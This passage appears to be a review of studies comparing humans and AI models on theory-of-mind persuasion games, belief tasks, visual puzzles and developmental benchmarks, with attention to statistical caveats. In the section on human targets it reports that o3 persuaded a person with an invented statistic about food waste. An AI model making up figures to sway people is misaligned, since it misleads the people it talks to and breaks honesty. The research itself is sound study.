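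In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, o1-preview told the target so much early on that the game became unwinnable, because it couldn't take back what it had disclosed. This almost never happened in its REVEALED games. Success rates for o1-preview and the other models were about the same after one message as after all eight, whereas people had won no games after their first message, 20% after the third and 29% after the eighth.

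Moore and colleagues then tried four variants of HIDDEN on the models, with 20 games each:

- They replaced the other player with an automated system for approving laboratory experiments, and avoided words such as "think" and "believe".
- They added a hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's knowledge and preferences.
- They showed the model a complete record of a perfectly played game.
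- They replaced free conversation with a fixed menu of moves, so that on each turn the model had to choose among asking certain kinds of question and disclosing certain facts.

All four variants made o1-preview ask more, but the reported gains in winning come from the last two. It won 60% of games after seeing a perfect game and 80% with the menu, the latter being about its level in REVEALED. Each figure is based on only 20 games, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 39% to 78% and 58% to 92%), but both are still well above its usual score in HIDDEN.

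DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models asked more questions, in some cases in every game, but didn't win more often. They had also done badly in REVEALED, so they evidently had trouble using the information even when they had it. o1-preview's problem was mainly that it didn't ask. No people played these variants, so it is unknown whether a menu or an example would have helped people as much. The section "Testing whether a reversal comes from a different mechanism" discusses what such changes can show.

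### The same result with o3

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and compared its results with the same human data. o3 won 65% of games in REVEALED and 6% in HIDDEN. As before, the model did better than people in REVEALED and worse in HIDDEN, where people's lead grew from 11 percentage points to 23.

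o3 did ask questions. In HIDDEN it asked 4.7 per game on average, against 6.1 for people, but it stated 5.3 facts where people stated 2.5. A persuader who drew five facts at random would win 7.4% of games by the formula above, so o3 did no better than that.

In one published game, for example, o3 opened with the claim that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. Its first question about the target's preferences came in its fourth message, and the answer revealed that the target disliked both effects.

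o3 appears to be the newest model with a published MindGames score, and there seem to be no results for any model released in 2026. Models have become much better at long tasks with many steps since o3, so its 6% is poor evidence about how current models would do. (A contest with the same name, NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge*, tests AI agents on other games, which involve deception and coordination.)

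### When the target is a person

The scripted target is an unusual conversation partner, so Moore and colleagues replaced it with people in two more experiments. In the first, 152 participants acted as persuaders or targets. The targets received the same kind of assigned likes, dislikes and partial information as the scripted target, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the second, with 79 participants, targets used their own values. They first answered survey questions, such as whether they would prefer public trust in language models to increase or decrease, and the persuader then tried to influence their real choice.

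The table gives the percentage of games that persuaders won, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | REVEALED | HIDDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
| Program | o1-preview | 78% (about 200) | about 18% (about 200) |
| Program | o3 | 65% (about 200) | 6% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned values | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
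| Person with own values | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |
| Person with own values | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |

The lead no longer reverses when the target is a person. o3 is ahead of human persuaders in all four comparisons, although only its leads in REVEALED are statistically significant. In HIDDEN, its leads of 51% to 34% with assigned values (p = 0.10) and 43% to 37% with the targets' own values could be due to chance.

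The human scores are also evidence against an order reversal. People did equally well in both conditions when the targets had assigned values. When targets had their own values, people did better in REVEALED, but the difference was not significant. Human targets make this a different task, but neither experiment suggests that people generally find HIDDEN easier.

Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, did not match the values assigned to them or inferred from the survey. With assigned values, this removed 182 of 366 completed games. With targets' own values, it removed 224 of 370, including 72% to 78% of o3's games but only 45% to 52% of those with human persuaders. The 94% for o3 is therefore based on only 18 games, of which it won 17.

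When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back in, o3 kept its leads in REVEALED. With targets' own values, it also gained a significant lead in HIDDEN. The last experiment had found that o3 benefited more than people from seeing the target's mental states, but this difference disappeared with those games included, and also after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once.

With human targets, o3 kept stating many facts but almost stopped asking questions. With assigned values in HIDDEN, it stated 4.4 facts per game, down from 5.3 with the program, and its questions fell from 4.7 to 0.4. It still won half its games. Moore and colleagues found that the program, given the same facts, would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of these games and 2% of those with human persuaders, so both o3 and the human persuaders were winning by means that would have failed against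 the program.

Human targets made the game easier. They often said what they wanted without being asked, and when two proposals tied, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the program always stuck to its first preference. Human targets almost never ended up with a worse proposal, by their assigned values, than the program would have chosen, so they were not simply making mistakes.

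o3 also offered arguments that went beyond the game's information, which specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect something. In a conversation about school lunches, it told the target that a longer menu would increase food waste by 15–20%, and the target came round to its proposal.

### Causes or associations

Moore and colleagues explain the results by two styles of theory of mind. In their account, people can use a *causal* theory of mind, treating beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so they notice when they don't know one of the causes and ask about it. o3 relies on an *associative* theory of mind, made up of learned links between signs of what someone thinks and what that person is likely to do. These links are enough in REVEALED, where a persuader can match the target's stated preferences to the available facts, and often with human targets too, because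 familiar arguments work on people. They are not enough when the persuader has to learn about the target by asking questions.

The persuaders' behaviour partly fits this account. When the screen showed the target's mental states, people cut their questions from 6.1 to 3.4 per game, while o3 cut its questions only from 4.7 to 3.3. People seem to have adjusted their questioning more to what they didn't know.

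Moore and colleagues concede that the same scores could have other causes. A model might be poor at planning several steps ahead, have too little working memory, or lose track of what it has and hasn't learned. It might also be unprepared for a partner that breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. The program never volunteers relevant information, although people usually do in the text that language models learn from.

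Errors in classifying messages are another possible cause. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages in which a human checker found a disclosed fact. Such errors could affect o3 and people differently, since o3 put more facts into its messages.

The follow-up also divides the game into two tasks: finding out what the target knows and wants, and working out which facts will change its choice. o3 was much better than people at the second and much worse at the first. This description is easier to defend than the contrast between causes and associations. To win in REVEALED, a persuader must predict how a new belief will combine with the target's desires to change its choice, which already looks like reasoning about causes. Finding out the target's mental states in HIDDEN takes only two questions, so a short program that asked what the target knows and likes, then added up the points, would win every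 game without any deep understanding of minds.

Against the scripted target, the score in HIDDEN depends heavily on whether the persuader asks about the target's mental states before trying to persuade it. o1-preview's 80% score with a menu of moves supports this, and suggests that the model could use that information once it had asked for it. But this result comes from 20 games with one model, and the follow-up did not report results on the variants for o3.

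### True and false beliefs

In other tests of theory of mind, the same condition is harder for both people and models. Two 2026 studies compared tasks about true beliefs with tasks about false ones.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, text versions of 13 standard psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. The false-belief test used the same written stories as the original human study, which had 49 participants.

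In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had 40 people and six models try to create beliefs in characters through actions. The player moves characters and objects between rooms, and each character believes only what it has seen. One goal is for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player puts Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception. For a true belief, the player only has to make sure that Olivia sees where the laptop ends up. The study included 160 tasks with true beliefs and 440 that involved false ones.

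The success rates for Slater and colleagues in this table follow from the statistics they published.

| Study | Group | True beliefs | False beliefs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | People | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | Average of 54 models | 89.2% | 77.2% | 12.0 |
| Slater and colleagues | People | 89.4% | 54.8% | 34.6 |
| Slater and colleagues | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 87.5% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
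| Slater and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 64.4% | 47.5% | 16.9 |

Every group in the table scores lower on false beliefs, so neither study contains an order reversal here. The evidence that people and models agree is much stronger in the second study. In CogBattery, people were almost perfect in both conditions, and the half-point difference is weak evidence of which one they found harder. The models also differed widely from one another. Depending on how the researchers presented the test, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly.

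In the study by Slater and colleagues, people's scores dropped more than the models' from true to false beliefs. People and GPT-5 were level on true beliefs, but GPT-5 was 25 points ahead on false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 25 points behind people on true beliefs and only 7 behind on false ones. Differences in how people and models took the test could explain part of this. People dragged pictures around a screen, because pilot participants had done unexpectedly badly with a text version, while the models worked in text. People also had to pass two practice tasks to take part.

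On another CogBattery task, repeating lists of digits, models did lead in one condition and people in another. Models were more accurate than people at repeating nine digits in the original order (75.0% against 32.7%) but less accurate at reversing three digits (61.1% against 96.1%). The lists differ in both length and direction, so this is not a clean reversal between two conditions. The digits also stayed in view for the models, so the comparison is not a fair test of memory. Repeating digits forward was easier than backward for both models and people.

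GPT-5's results also help narrow down what went wrong in MindGames. Slater and colleagues turned each task into ordinary questions about a finished story, so the models only had to say who believed what. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% of these spectator versions and 48% of the versions in which it had to act. GPT-5 passed 77% of the spectator versions and 80% of the others. So at least for GPT-5, planning to change a belief was no harder than describing one.

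In these tasks, though, the player knows everything the characters have seen and never has to ask them anything. The tasks are therefore closer to REVEALED, where reasoning models also beat people, than to HIDDEN. The study has no counterpart to HIDDEN, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would have asked the questions that o1-preview and o3 didn't ask.

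## Pictures, text and spatial layout

In the belief-planning study by Slater and colleagues, people dragged pictures around a screen while the models read and wrote text. Researchers often give people pictures and models text, which can distort a comparison because changing the format sometimes alters a model's score far more than a person's.

### How a model receives a grid

Suppose a puzzle shows a three-by-three grid, black except for a yellow diagonal. To turn it into text, a researcher gives each colour a number, such as 0 for black and 4 for yellow, and writes out the rows: 4 0 0, then 0 4 0, then 0 0 4.

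A language model splits this text into *tokens*, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or single digits. The cells reach the model as symbols with exact values, so it doesn't need to find their edges or tell yellow from orange. Line breaks show where each row ends, but the model has to work out the columns, because the cell directly below another one comes several symbols later.

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) describes how models usually process pictures. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, and a language model receives them together with the written prompt. Many encoders cut the image into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. The patches may not line up with the cells of the puzzle, so the model has to work out the number of rows and the position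 and colour of each cell. If it counts four rows instead of three, its answer will be wrong however well it reasons. The language model can also fail to use information the encoder has captured. Budny and colleagues cite earlier research in which the language model failed simple visual tasks even though the encoder's output contained enough information to solve them.

A person would spot the yellow diagonal at once in the picture and almost as fast in the nine digits. But in a grid of 900 digits, people would probably struggle to see any shape. People find the two formats about equally easy only if the layout is small or the text gives its parts convenient names, such as "box 7".

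### Searching boxes with and without a record

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models and a small group of people versions of three tests that psychologists use to assess memory and reasoning. In the spatial working memory test, an object is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens one box at a time until they find the object, which then moves to a box where they have not yet found it. The game continues until the player has found the object in every box. The easy version has eight boxes and one object, and the hard version has twelve boxes and two objects.

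The score combines progress with the avoidance of pointless moves:

score = (finds made / finds required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

Errors include reopening a box that can no longer hold an object, reopening one just found empty, and choosing a place with no box. A player who makes 6 of 8 finds in 40 guesses, with 10 errors, scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

The boxes are numbered in the text version, while the picture version shows them on a grid and the player answers with coordinates. A third version adds written feedback to the picture. The models always received a record of their earlier moves, since they keep nothing between turns unless researchers send it again. Eleven people played both with and without one.

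| | Text, easy | Text, hard | Picture, easy | Picture, hard | Picture and text, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without a record | 0.929 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.845 |
| People with a record | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.631 | 0.989 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.963 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.630 | 0.005 | 0.265 |
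| Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The format had no significant effect on people (p = 0.119), but the record significantly raised their average from 0.900 to 0.981. Participants blamed their errors mainly on forgetting which boxes they had opened. All ten models scored at least 0.95 on the easy text version, but six scored below 0.05 on the easy picture version.

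People with a record are the fairer comparison, because the models had one too. These people did better with text at both levels of difficulty, though only very slightly. Most of the models also did better with text, so there is no order reversal. People without a record did slightly better with pictures. Comparing only their scores with GPT-5's would suggest an order reversal, but the difference between people's scores with text and pictures could easily be due to chance. There is nominally a lead reversal on the hard version, where GPT-5 was 0.03 ahead of people with text and 0.33 behind them with pictures. But the lead with text is tiny, both text scores are near the maximum, and GPT-5 played only three games in each condition. The firm result is that many models did much worse with pictures than with text, while people did about equally well with both.

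Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they already have. The effect of the record fits the claim about people well, but the claim about models is less certain because many of their errors came from misreading the picture. In the easy picture version, Grok 4.1 Fast made an average of 51 of its 64 guesses at places with no box. GPT-5's errors in the hard version were more evenly mixed, and written feedback raised its score from 0.631 to 0.989. The same feedback barely helped Grok 4.1 Fast, which still had to read coordinates off the grid. The text version never asks for coordinates, so the two versions differ in the form of the answer as well as the question.

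The study also contains what looks like a large order reversal on a version of Raven's matrices, a test in which the player works out which item completes a three-by-three pattern. People scored 43% on multiple-choice text puzzles and 81% on picture puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 54% on text and about 28% on pictures. However, the text puzzles required rules about strings of characters, such as how many vowels each string contained, while the picture puzzles used arrangements of shapes. Nine people took the text test, and the human score for pictures came from a different group in an earlier study. Because the puzzles differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the difficulty of counting vowels.

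### Right answers for unintended reasons

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models the same puzzles as pictures and as text. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside or above and below. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

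The percentages below are for fully correct grids on the first attempt. The models had a medium allowance for reasoning, and in the last column they could also write and run Python code.

| | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |
| o3 (April 2025) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

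People were tested only on pictures, so these results can't show whether people and models find opposite formats harder. People would probably find rows of digits harder than coloured grids, which would be an order reversal, but nobody has tested them on the text version. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids that Claude had laid out incorrectly, its score with text rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about level with people, but its score with pictures did not change.

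They also asked each test-taker to state the rule. A rule could work on all the examples and still miss the intended idea. In one puzzle, the correct answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. The numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so a person looking at the picture could not see what this rule depended on.

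Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. When the models worked with text and Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. The human share would be 26%, close to that of o3 and Gemini, if all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, and about 9% if they resembled the classified ones. People also never saw the number codes, so they could not use the same shortcuts.

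With pictures, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the gap was wider, at 23.5% against 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. They also had to turn the picture into rows of digits for their answer, while people used an editor to colour in the cells.

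The study also contains a clearer reversal, which the answer format may explain. People solved 89% of the puzzles about cleaning up stray cells and 61% of those about counting. With text and Python, o3 solved 47% of the cleanup puzzles and 80% of the counting puzzles, and the other three reasoning models in that comparison also did better on counting. With pictures, the format people used, o3 again did better on counting (53%, compared with 23% on cleanup). Chance may have exaggerated the contrast, because each of o3's scores comes from only 30 grids and these two concepts stand out from a list of 16. Still, the answers to counting puzzles are usually small grids, while the answers to cleanup puzzles reproduce almost the whole original grid. Some people mentioned a "Copy" button when they explained their rules. If it copied the original grid, they only had to erase the stray cells, while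 the models had to write out every cell.

A model's score on text puzzles also depends on which characters the researcher chooses. In a follow-up on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". GPT-5.2 (December 2025) solved 77% and 81% of the puzzles in two runs with digits, but only 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers suspect that the model did better with digits because it had been trained on such puzzles in that format. It might also have had more trouble splitting rows of punctuation into separate cells.

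### Overlap, counting and rotation

Pictures can also vary in difficulty while the format stays the same. Budny and colleagues tested people and several models, including GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), on three kinds of visual task. They suspected that the models could not examine a picture step by step, as people do when they count objects one at a time. They used people's response times as a rough measure of how many steps a picture needed.

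In the first task, five of six drawings followed a geometric rule, such as having a right angle, and the test-taker had to find the one that broke it. Across 37 rules, the models were less accurate on those that took people longer (r = −0.73). The second task was to count between one and eight shapes, which either overlapped or stood apart. As the number of shapes rose, people slowed down and models made more mistakes, with a correlation of −0.97. The third task showed two letters at different angles and asked whether they were the same or mirror images. For rotations of up to 90 degrees, the correlation was −0.88. (The section "Elementary and advanced abilities" compares children and models on rotation in two and three dimensions.)

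The negative correlation between human response times and model accuracy indicates agreement rather than a reversal, because long response times and low accuracy are both signs of difficulty. People and models found the same pictures hard. In the geometry task, their accuracy was also positively correlated (r = 0.75). On harder pictures, people mostly took longer while models made more errors, so the gap in accuracy widened without any change in the order of difficulty.

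Giving each overlapping shape its own colour made the models significantly better at counting, but did not reliably make people faster or more accurate. Budny and colleagues suggest that models can list "the red shape" and "the blue shape" in words, but cannot easily refer to one of several identical grey shapes. The effect of training models to reason at length supports this explanation. The training brought accuracy to 99.7% when the shapes were separate and had different colours, but did not significantly help when they overlapped.

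The correlations alone are weaker evidence for a problem with step-by-step vision. People take longer over a picture for many reasons, including small details and unclear edges, and any of these could also mislead a model. The correlation of −0.97 is between two averages that both change steadily as shapes are added, so it would be strong under many explanations. Budny and colleagues therefore also gave o3 tools for cropping and rotating images. With these, it was almost perfect on the rotated letters and on shapes that stood apart, but no better than before on overlapping ones. A missing operation is therefore a plausible cause of the rotation errors, although a tool that rotates the image also performs most of the task for the model.

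### When agreement changes sign

The most recent of these comparisons found that people and models agreed about which puzzles of one kind were hard, but disagreed about which kinds were hard. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, tested 521 people and three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used five families of puzzle, each with several correct answers:

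- Arithmetic puzzles ask for a way to make 24 from four numbers. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 work.
- Maze puzzles ask for one of the shortest paths through a small maze.
- Rook puzzles ask for tokens to go on a board so that no two share a row or column.
- Minesweeper puzzles ask for a hidden square that must be safe, or must contain a mine.
- Sudoku puzzles ask for an empty square where a given digit can legally go.

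The results on difficulty come from 104 of the people, who each attempted the same 100 puzzles, 20 from each family. The other 417 took part in experiments with altered versions. Accuracy was too high to rank the puzzles well, at 90.5% for people and at least 98% for each model, so Wang and colleagues measured how long people took to reach a correct answer and how many reasoning tokens the models used. They took logarithms of these measures and compared each puzzle with the average for the same group, so a score showed whether a puzzle was relatively hard for people or for a particular model.

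By this measure, arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for every model and easier than average for people. But within families, the average correlation between people and a model ranged from 0.59 for GPT to 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the correlations between models. When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models fell to between −0.51 and −0.32.

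A small invented example shows how both results can be true. It uses raw times and token counts to keep the sums short.

| Puzzle | People's time (seconds) | Model's reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 40 | 200 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 50 | 300 |
| Arithmetic 3 | 60 | 400 |
| Maze 1 | 10 | 800 |
| Maze 2 | 20 | 900 |
| Maze 3 | 30 | 1,000 |

Within each family, the puzzles that take people longer also take the model more tokens, and the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six puzzles, however, it is −0.72. The sign of the correlation can be found by multiplying each puzzle's differences from the overall averages of 35 seconds and 600 tokens, then adding the products. Arithmetic 1 takes people 5 seconds more than average and the model 400 tokens fewer, so its product is 5 × (−400) = −2,000. The six products add up to −23,000, so the correlation is negative. Differences within the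 families contribute +4,000 to this total, but the difference between arithmetic and mazes contributes −27,000.

People's response times could help somebody choose the harder of two mazes for a model, but would mislead somebody choosing between a maze and an arithmetic puzzle. The pooled correlation depends on the mix of puzzles, so a test without mazes or arithmetic could give quite a different result. The correlations within families are averages over uneven results. Between people and GPT, the correlation was 0.85 for rook puzzles but only 0.17 for Sudoku, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

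The models received every puzzle as an image, including the arithmetic ones, so the contrast between arithmetic and mazes is not one between text and pictures. A model can easily turn an image of four numbers into text and do the rest of the work in words and symbols. For a maze, it has to recover the positions of all the walls. This may be why the models used more tokens on mazes, but the study did not include a text version of the mazes to test that explanation.

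Seconds and tokens don't need a common scale to show a reversed order, but either measure could include work unrelated to finding the solution. A model might use many tokens to write down the layout of a maze that it then solves easily, and people might need extra time to enter a sum. The families are also different tasks, so larger mazes or easier sums could change the order for people. The result is good evidence that effort follows different patterns in people and models, but two matched versions of one puzzle would provide stronger evidence of a reversal in difficulty.

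The study mainly examined which correct answer people and models chose. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of answers on a scale from 0 (every response the same) to 1 (responses spread evenly over all the correct answers). People averaged 0.82, compared with 0.29 for GPT, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.48 for Claude. The order of the tasks was reversed here too, with people's answers varying more on Sudoku (0.91) than on arithmetic (0.68) and GPT's varying more on arithmetic (0.45) than on Sudoku (0.02). But the human figures describe differences among about a hundred people, while each model's figures describe repeated answers from one system. A single person who solved the same Sudoku a hundred times might also keep choosing the same square.

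Flipping a Minesweeper or Sudoku board left the same answers correct, but it strongly changed which of them the models picked and had little effect on people's choices. The models therefore seem to depend partly on where things are in the image, even when they solve the puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors had near-perfect accuracy, so they could read small boards from images reliably. This is a reason not to apply o3's results on ConceptARC to newer models, although the newer models did not have to reproduce whole grids here.

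Pooling can also make people and models look more alike. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked ten conditions by score, six from the box test and four from a card-sorting test in which the player has to discover a rule that changes without warning. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring. Finding a new rule usually takes at least one wrong guess, which limits the score for that rule to about 0.83, so people and strong models tend to score lower on the cards than on the boxes. Across the six box conditions alone, the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro but only 0.23 for GPT-5. Six conditions with nearly equal human scores are too few for a precise estimate, but GPT-5's agreement with people is clearly less certain than its pooled correlation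 suggests.

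## Elementary and advanced abilities

Child development gives researchers a reason to expect some abilities to come before others. Children learn that a hidden toy still exists years before they can work out which way a row of gears will turn, so we would expect anybody who understands gears to be able to keep track of a toy. Yet some AI models that accept images do well on questions about machines and badly on questions about hidden objects. Before Wang and colleagues' study, nobody had a similarly strong reason to expect people to find sums harder than mazes.

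### The order in which children learn

*Core knowledge* is the basic understanding of objects, number, space and other people's actions that children show very early in life. In a classic test, a child finds a toy under cup A several times, then watches somebody move it to cup B. Younger infants often still look under cup A.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested whether models lack this knowledge. They chose 12 abilities and assigned them to stages of childhood described by the psychologist Jean Piaget:

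- **Sensorimotor stage (birth to about 2):** seeing where one object ends and another begins, knowing that objects hold together as they move, knowing that they still exist when hidden, understanding where they are, and recognising that they keep their size, shape and colour when they look different.
- **Concrete operational stage (from about 7):** predicting how objects will move or fall, seeing a scene from somebody else's position, knowing that water keeps its volume when poured into a wider glass, and understanding categories (all roses are flowers, but not all flowers are roses).
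- **Formal operational stage (from about 11 or 12):** understanding intentions, reasoning about machines, and using tools.

They set no questions for the stage between 2 and 7, which they regard mainly as a transition.

The order matters because later abilities are supposed to build on earlier ones. According to Li and colleagues, children usually learn to imagine another person's perspective between the ages of 3 and 6, which helps them to understand intentions fully by about age 12. A person with the later ability should therefore have the earlier one too. But adults acquired all 12 abilities long ago, and they may not find the ones that children learn later any harder.

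### Scores by developmental stage

The resulting benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos, with at least 95 for each ability. In one kind of video, a ball goes under one of several cups, somebody shuffles the cups, and the test-taker has to say where the ball is. Li and colleagues report results for 230 models, although according to their appendix only 219 remained after they removed those that gave too many unusable answers. They asked each question several times with the options in a different order, so that a model couldn't gain from favoring, say, option A.

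The table gives averages for each stage, calculated from the published scores with equal weight for each ability.

| | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| o1 (2024) | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 71% | 57% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 67% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 61% | 52% | 79% |

Human scores are high and rise by only about three points from the earliest stage to the latest. The models' scores also rise, so there is no order reversal between stages. o1 nominally shows a lead reversal, because people are 14 points ahead of it on the earliest abilities and 3 points behind on the latest. The 14-point gap is the more reliable of the two. Li and colleagues describe testing only 20 people, all workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and a 3-point lead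 over such a small group could easily be due to chance. The overall human average is also uncertain, because the results table gives 87.0% but the gaps between people and models quoted in the text imply 90.8%.

The clearest reversal in the data is between two abilities that both belong to Piaget's concrete operational stage, so the order of his stages can't explain it. People scored 92% on perspective-taking and 72% on categories, while o1 scored 55% and 75%. Across all 12 abilities, the rank correlation between people's scores and o1's is only about 0.10. It rises to 0.43 without the perspective-taking questions, so that one ability accounts for much of the disagreement.

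These are still comparisons between different tasks. Questions about tools need only one image, while questions about conservation of volume need a video, so a model that handles video badly will seem to lack an early ability. Li and colleagues checked for this by analysing each input format separately, and found the same pattern in all of them. The check is weak for hidden objects, though, because fewer than ten of those questions use a single image. Li and colleagues also made the questions harder than the originals used with children, reasoning that the models already know as much as educated adults, but they may not have made every ability harder by the same amount. Following a ball through a long shuffle can be more difficult than choosing a tool to open a tin, even though infants know that a hidden ball still exists and don't know how to open a tin.

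The scale of their main graph is also a problem. They divided each score by the chance level to allow for guessing, so a perfect score is worth 2 on true-or-false questions and 4 on questions with four options. Equal ability would therefore look unequal wherever the mix of formats differed. The raw scores show a similar upward trend, so this correction did not create the result.

The placement of some abilities is also debatable. Li and colleagues place understanding intentions in early adolescence, but one of their examples, realising that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink, seems to develop earlier. They also cite a study in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort that person made to reach it. However, moving intentions to the earliest stage would raise o1's average there only from 70% to 73%, so the gap does not depend on where intentions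 are placed.

Eight of the 30 models with published scores for each ability don't fit the pattern, because they did worse on the formal operational stage than on the sensorimotor one. Seven of these scored 55% to 83% on perspective and 24% to 35% on intentions, roughly the reverse of what most other models got. These models may really be different, or somebody may have swapped two columns when compiling the table.

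### Bridges that really get narrower

A high score on an advanced ability could come from a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested for this with a method they call *concept hacking*, in which they altered 45 of their questions to reverse the correct answer while keeping the wording the same.

In one pair, the ordinary picture shows a bridge that stretches out to sea. It looks narrower in the distance, and the test-taker has to recognise that its real width doesn't change. In the altered picture, the viewing angle and surroundings are the same, but the bridge really does taper. Li and colleagues interpret the four possible results as follows:

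| Ordinary picture | Altered picture | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | A shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | No core knowledge; right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | No core knowledge |

People did about equally well on both versions, but almost no model did, though most scored above chance on both. Some models did well on ordinary pictures and worse than chance on altered ones, while others had the opposite pattern. GPT-4o was in the first group, and its written explanations show how it went wrong. When shown the tapering bridge, it explained that converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width, which is true of the ordinary picture but not the altered one.

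This comparison is better evidence than the stage averages because the two pictures differ in one controlled respect. It shows that GPT-4o's success on the ordinary questions depended partly on expectations about such scenes. The opposite pattern is harder to interpret, because a model that answers "narrower" for every bridge will fail all the ordinary questions and pass all the altered ones, whatever it understands about perspective. In FriendBench, a similar preference for one answer produced opposite profiles in people and models that were almost equally good at telling friends from strangers.

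### Model size

Li and colleagues also asked whether larger models do better on the early abilities. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size for each ability. The open-source models ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For seven of the nine abilities in the two earlier stages, accuracy rose significantly less with size than it did for the formal operational abilities, and larger models did worse on one of the seven, perspective. The other two abilities were categories and the constancy of size, shape and colour.

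Training models to reason at length didn't help much either. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training and found no significant difference on 10 of the 12 abilities. On perspective, the reasoning models did worse. But giving models a short description of the concept that a question was testing raised accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. If so, models fail partly because they don't use what they know, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader conclusion that the knowledge is absent.

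They conclude that making models larger will not by itself supply core knowledge. The evidence supports this for the models and sizes they tested. It is little help in predicting the effect of changes to training data or to how models process images, both of which can improve without a change in size.

### Children on the same tasks

Comparing models with adults is an awkward way to test a theory about childhood. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and 19 smaller ones that anyone can download. The six multiple-choice tasks covered vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, theory of mind, completing patterns of shapes, and mental rotation (working out what a shape would look like if turned).

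The children did not all see the same questions, because the software chose harder ones for children who were doing well. Raw percentages would therefore make hard questions look too easy. Tan and colleagues instead used a statistical model that gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

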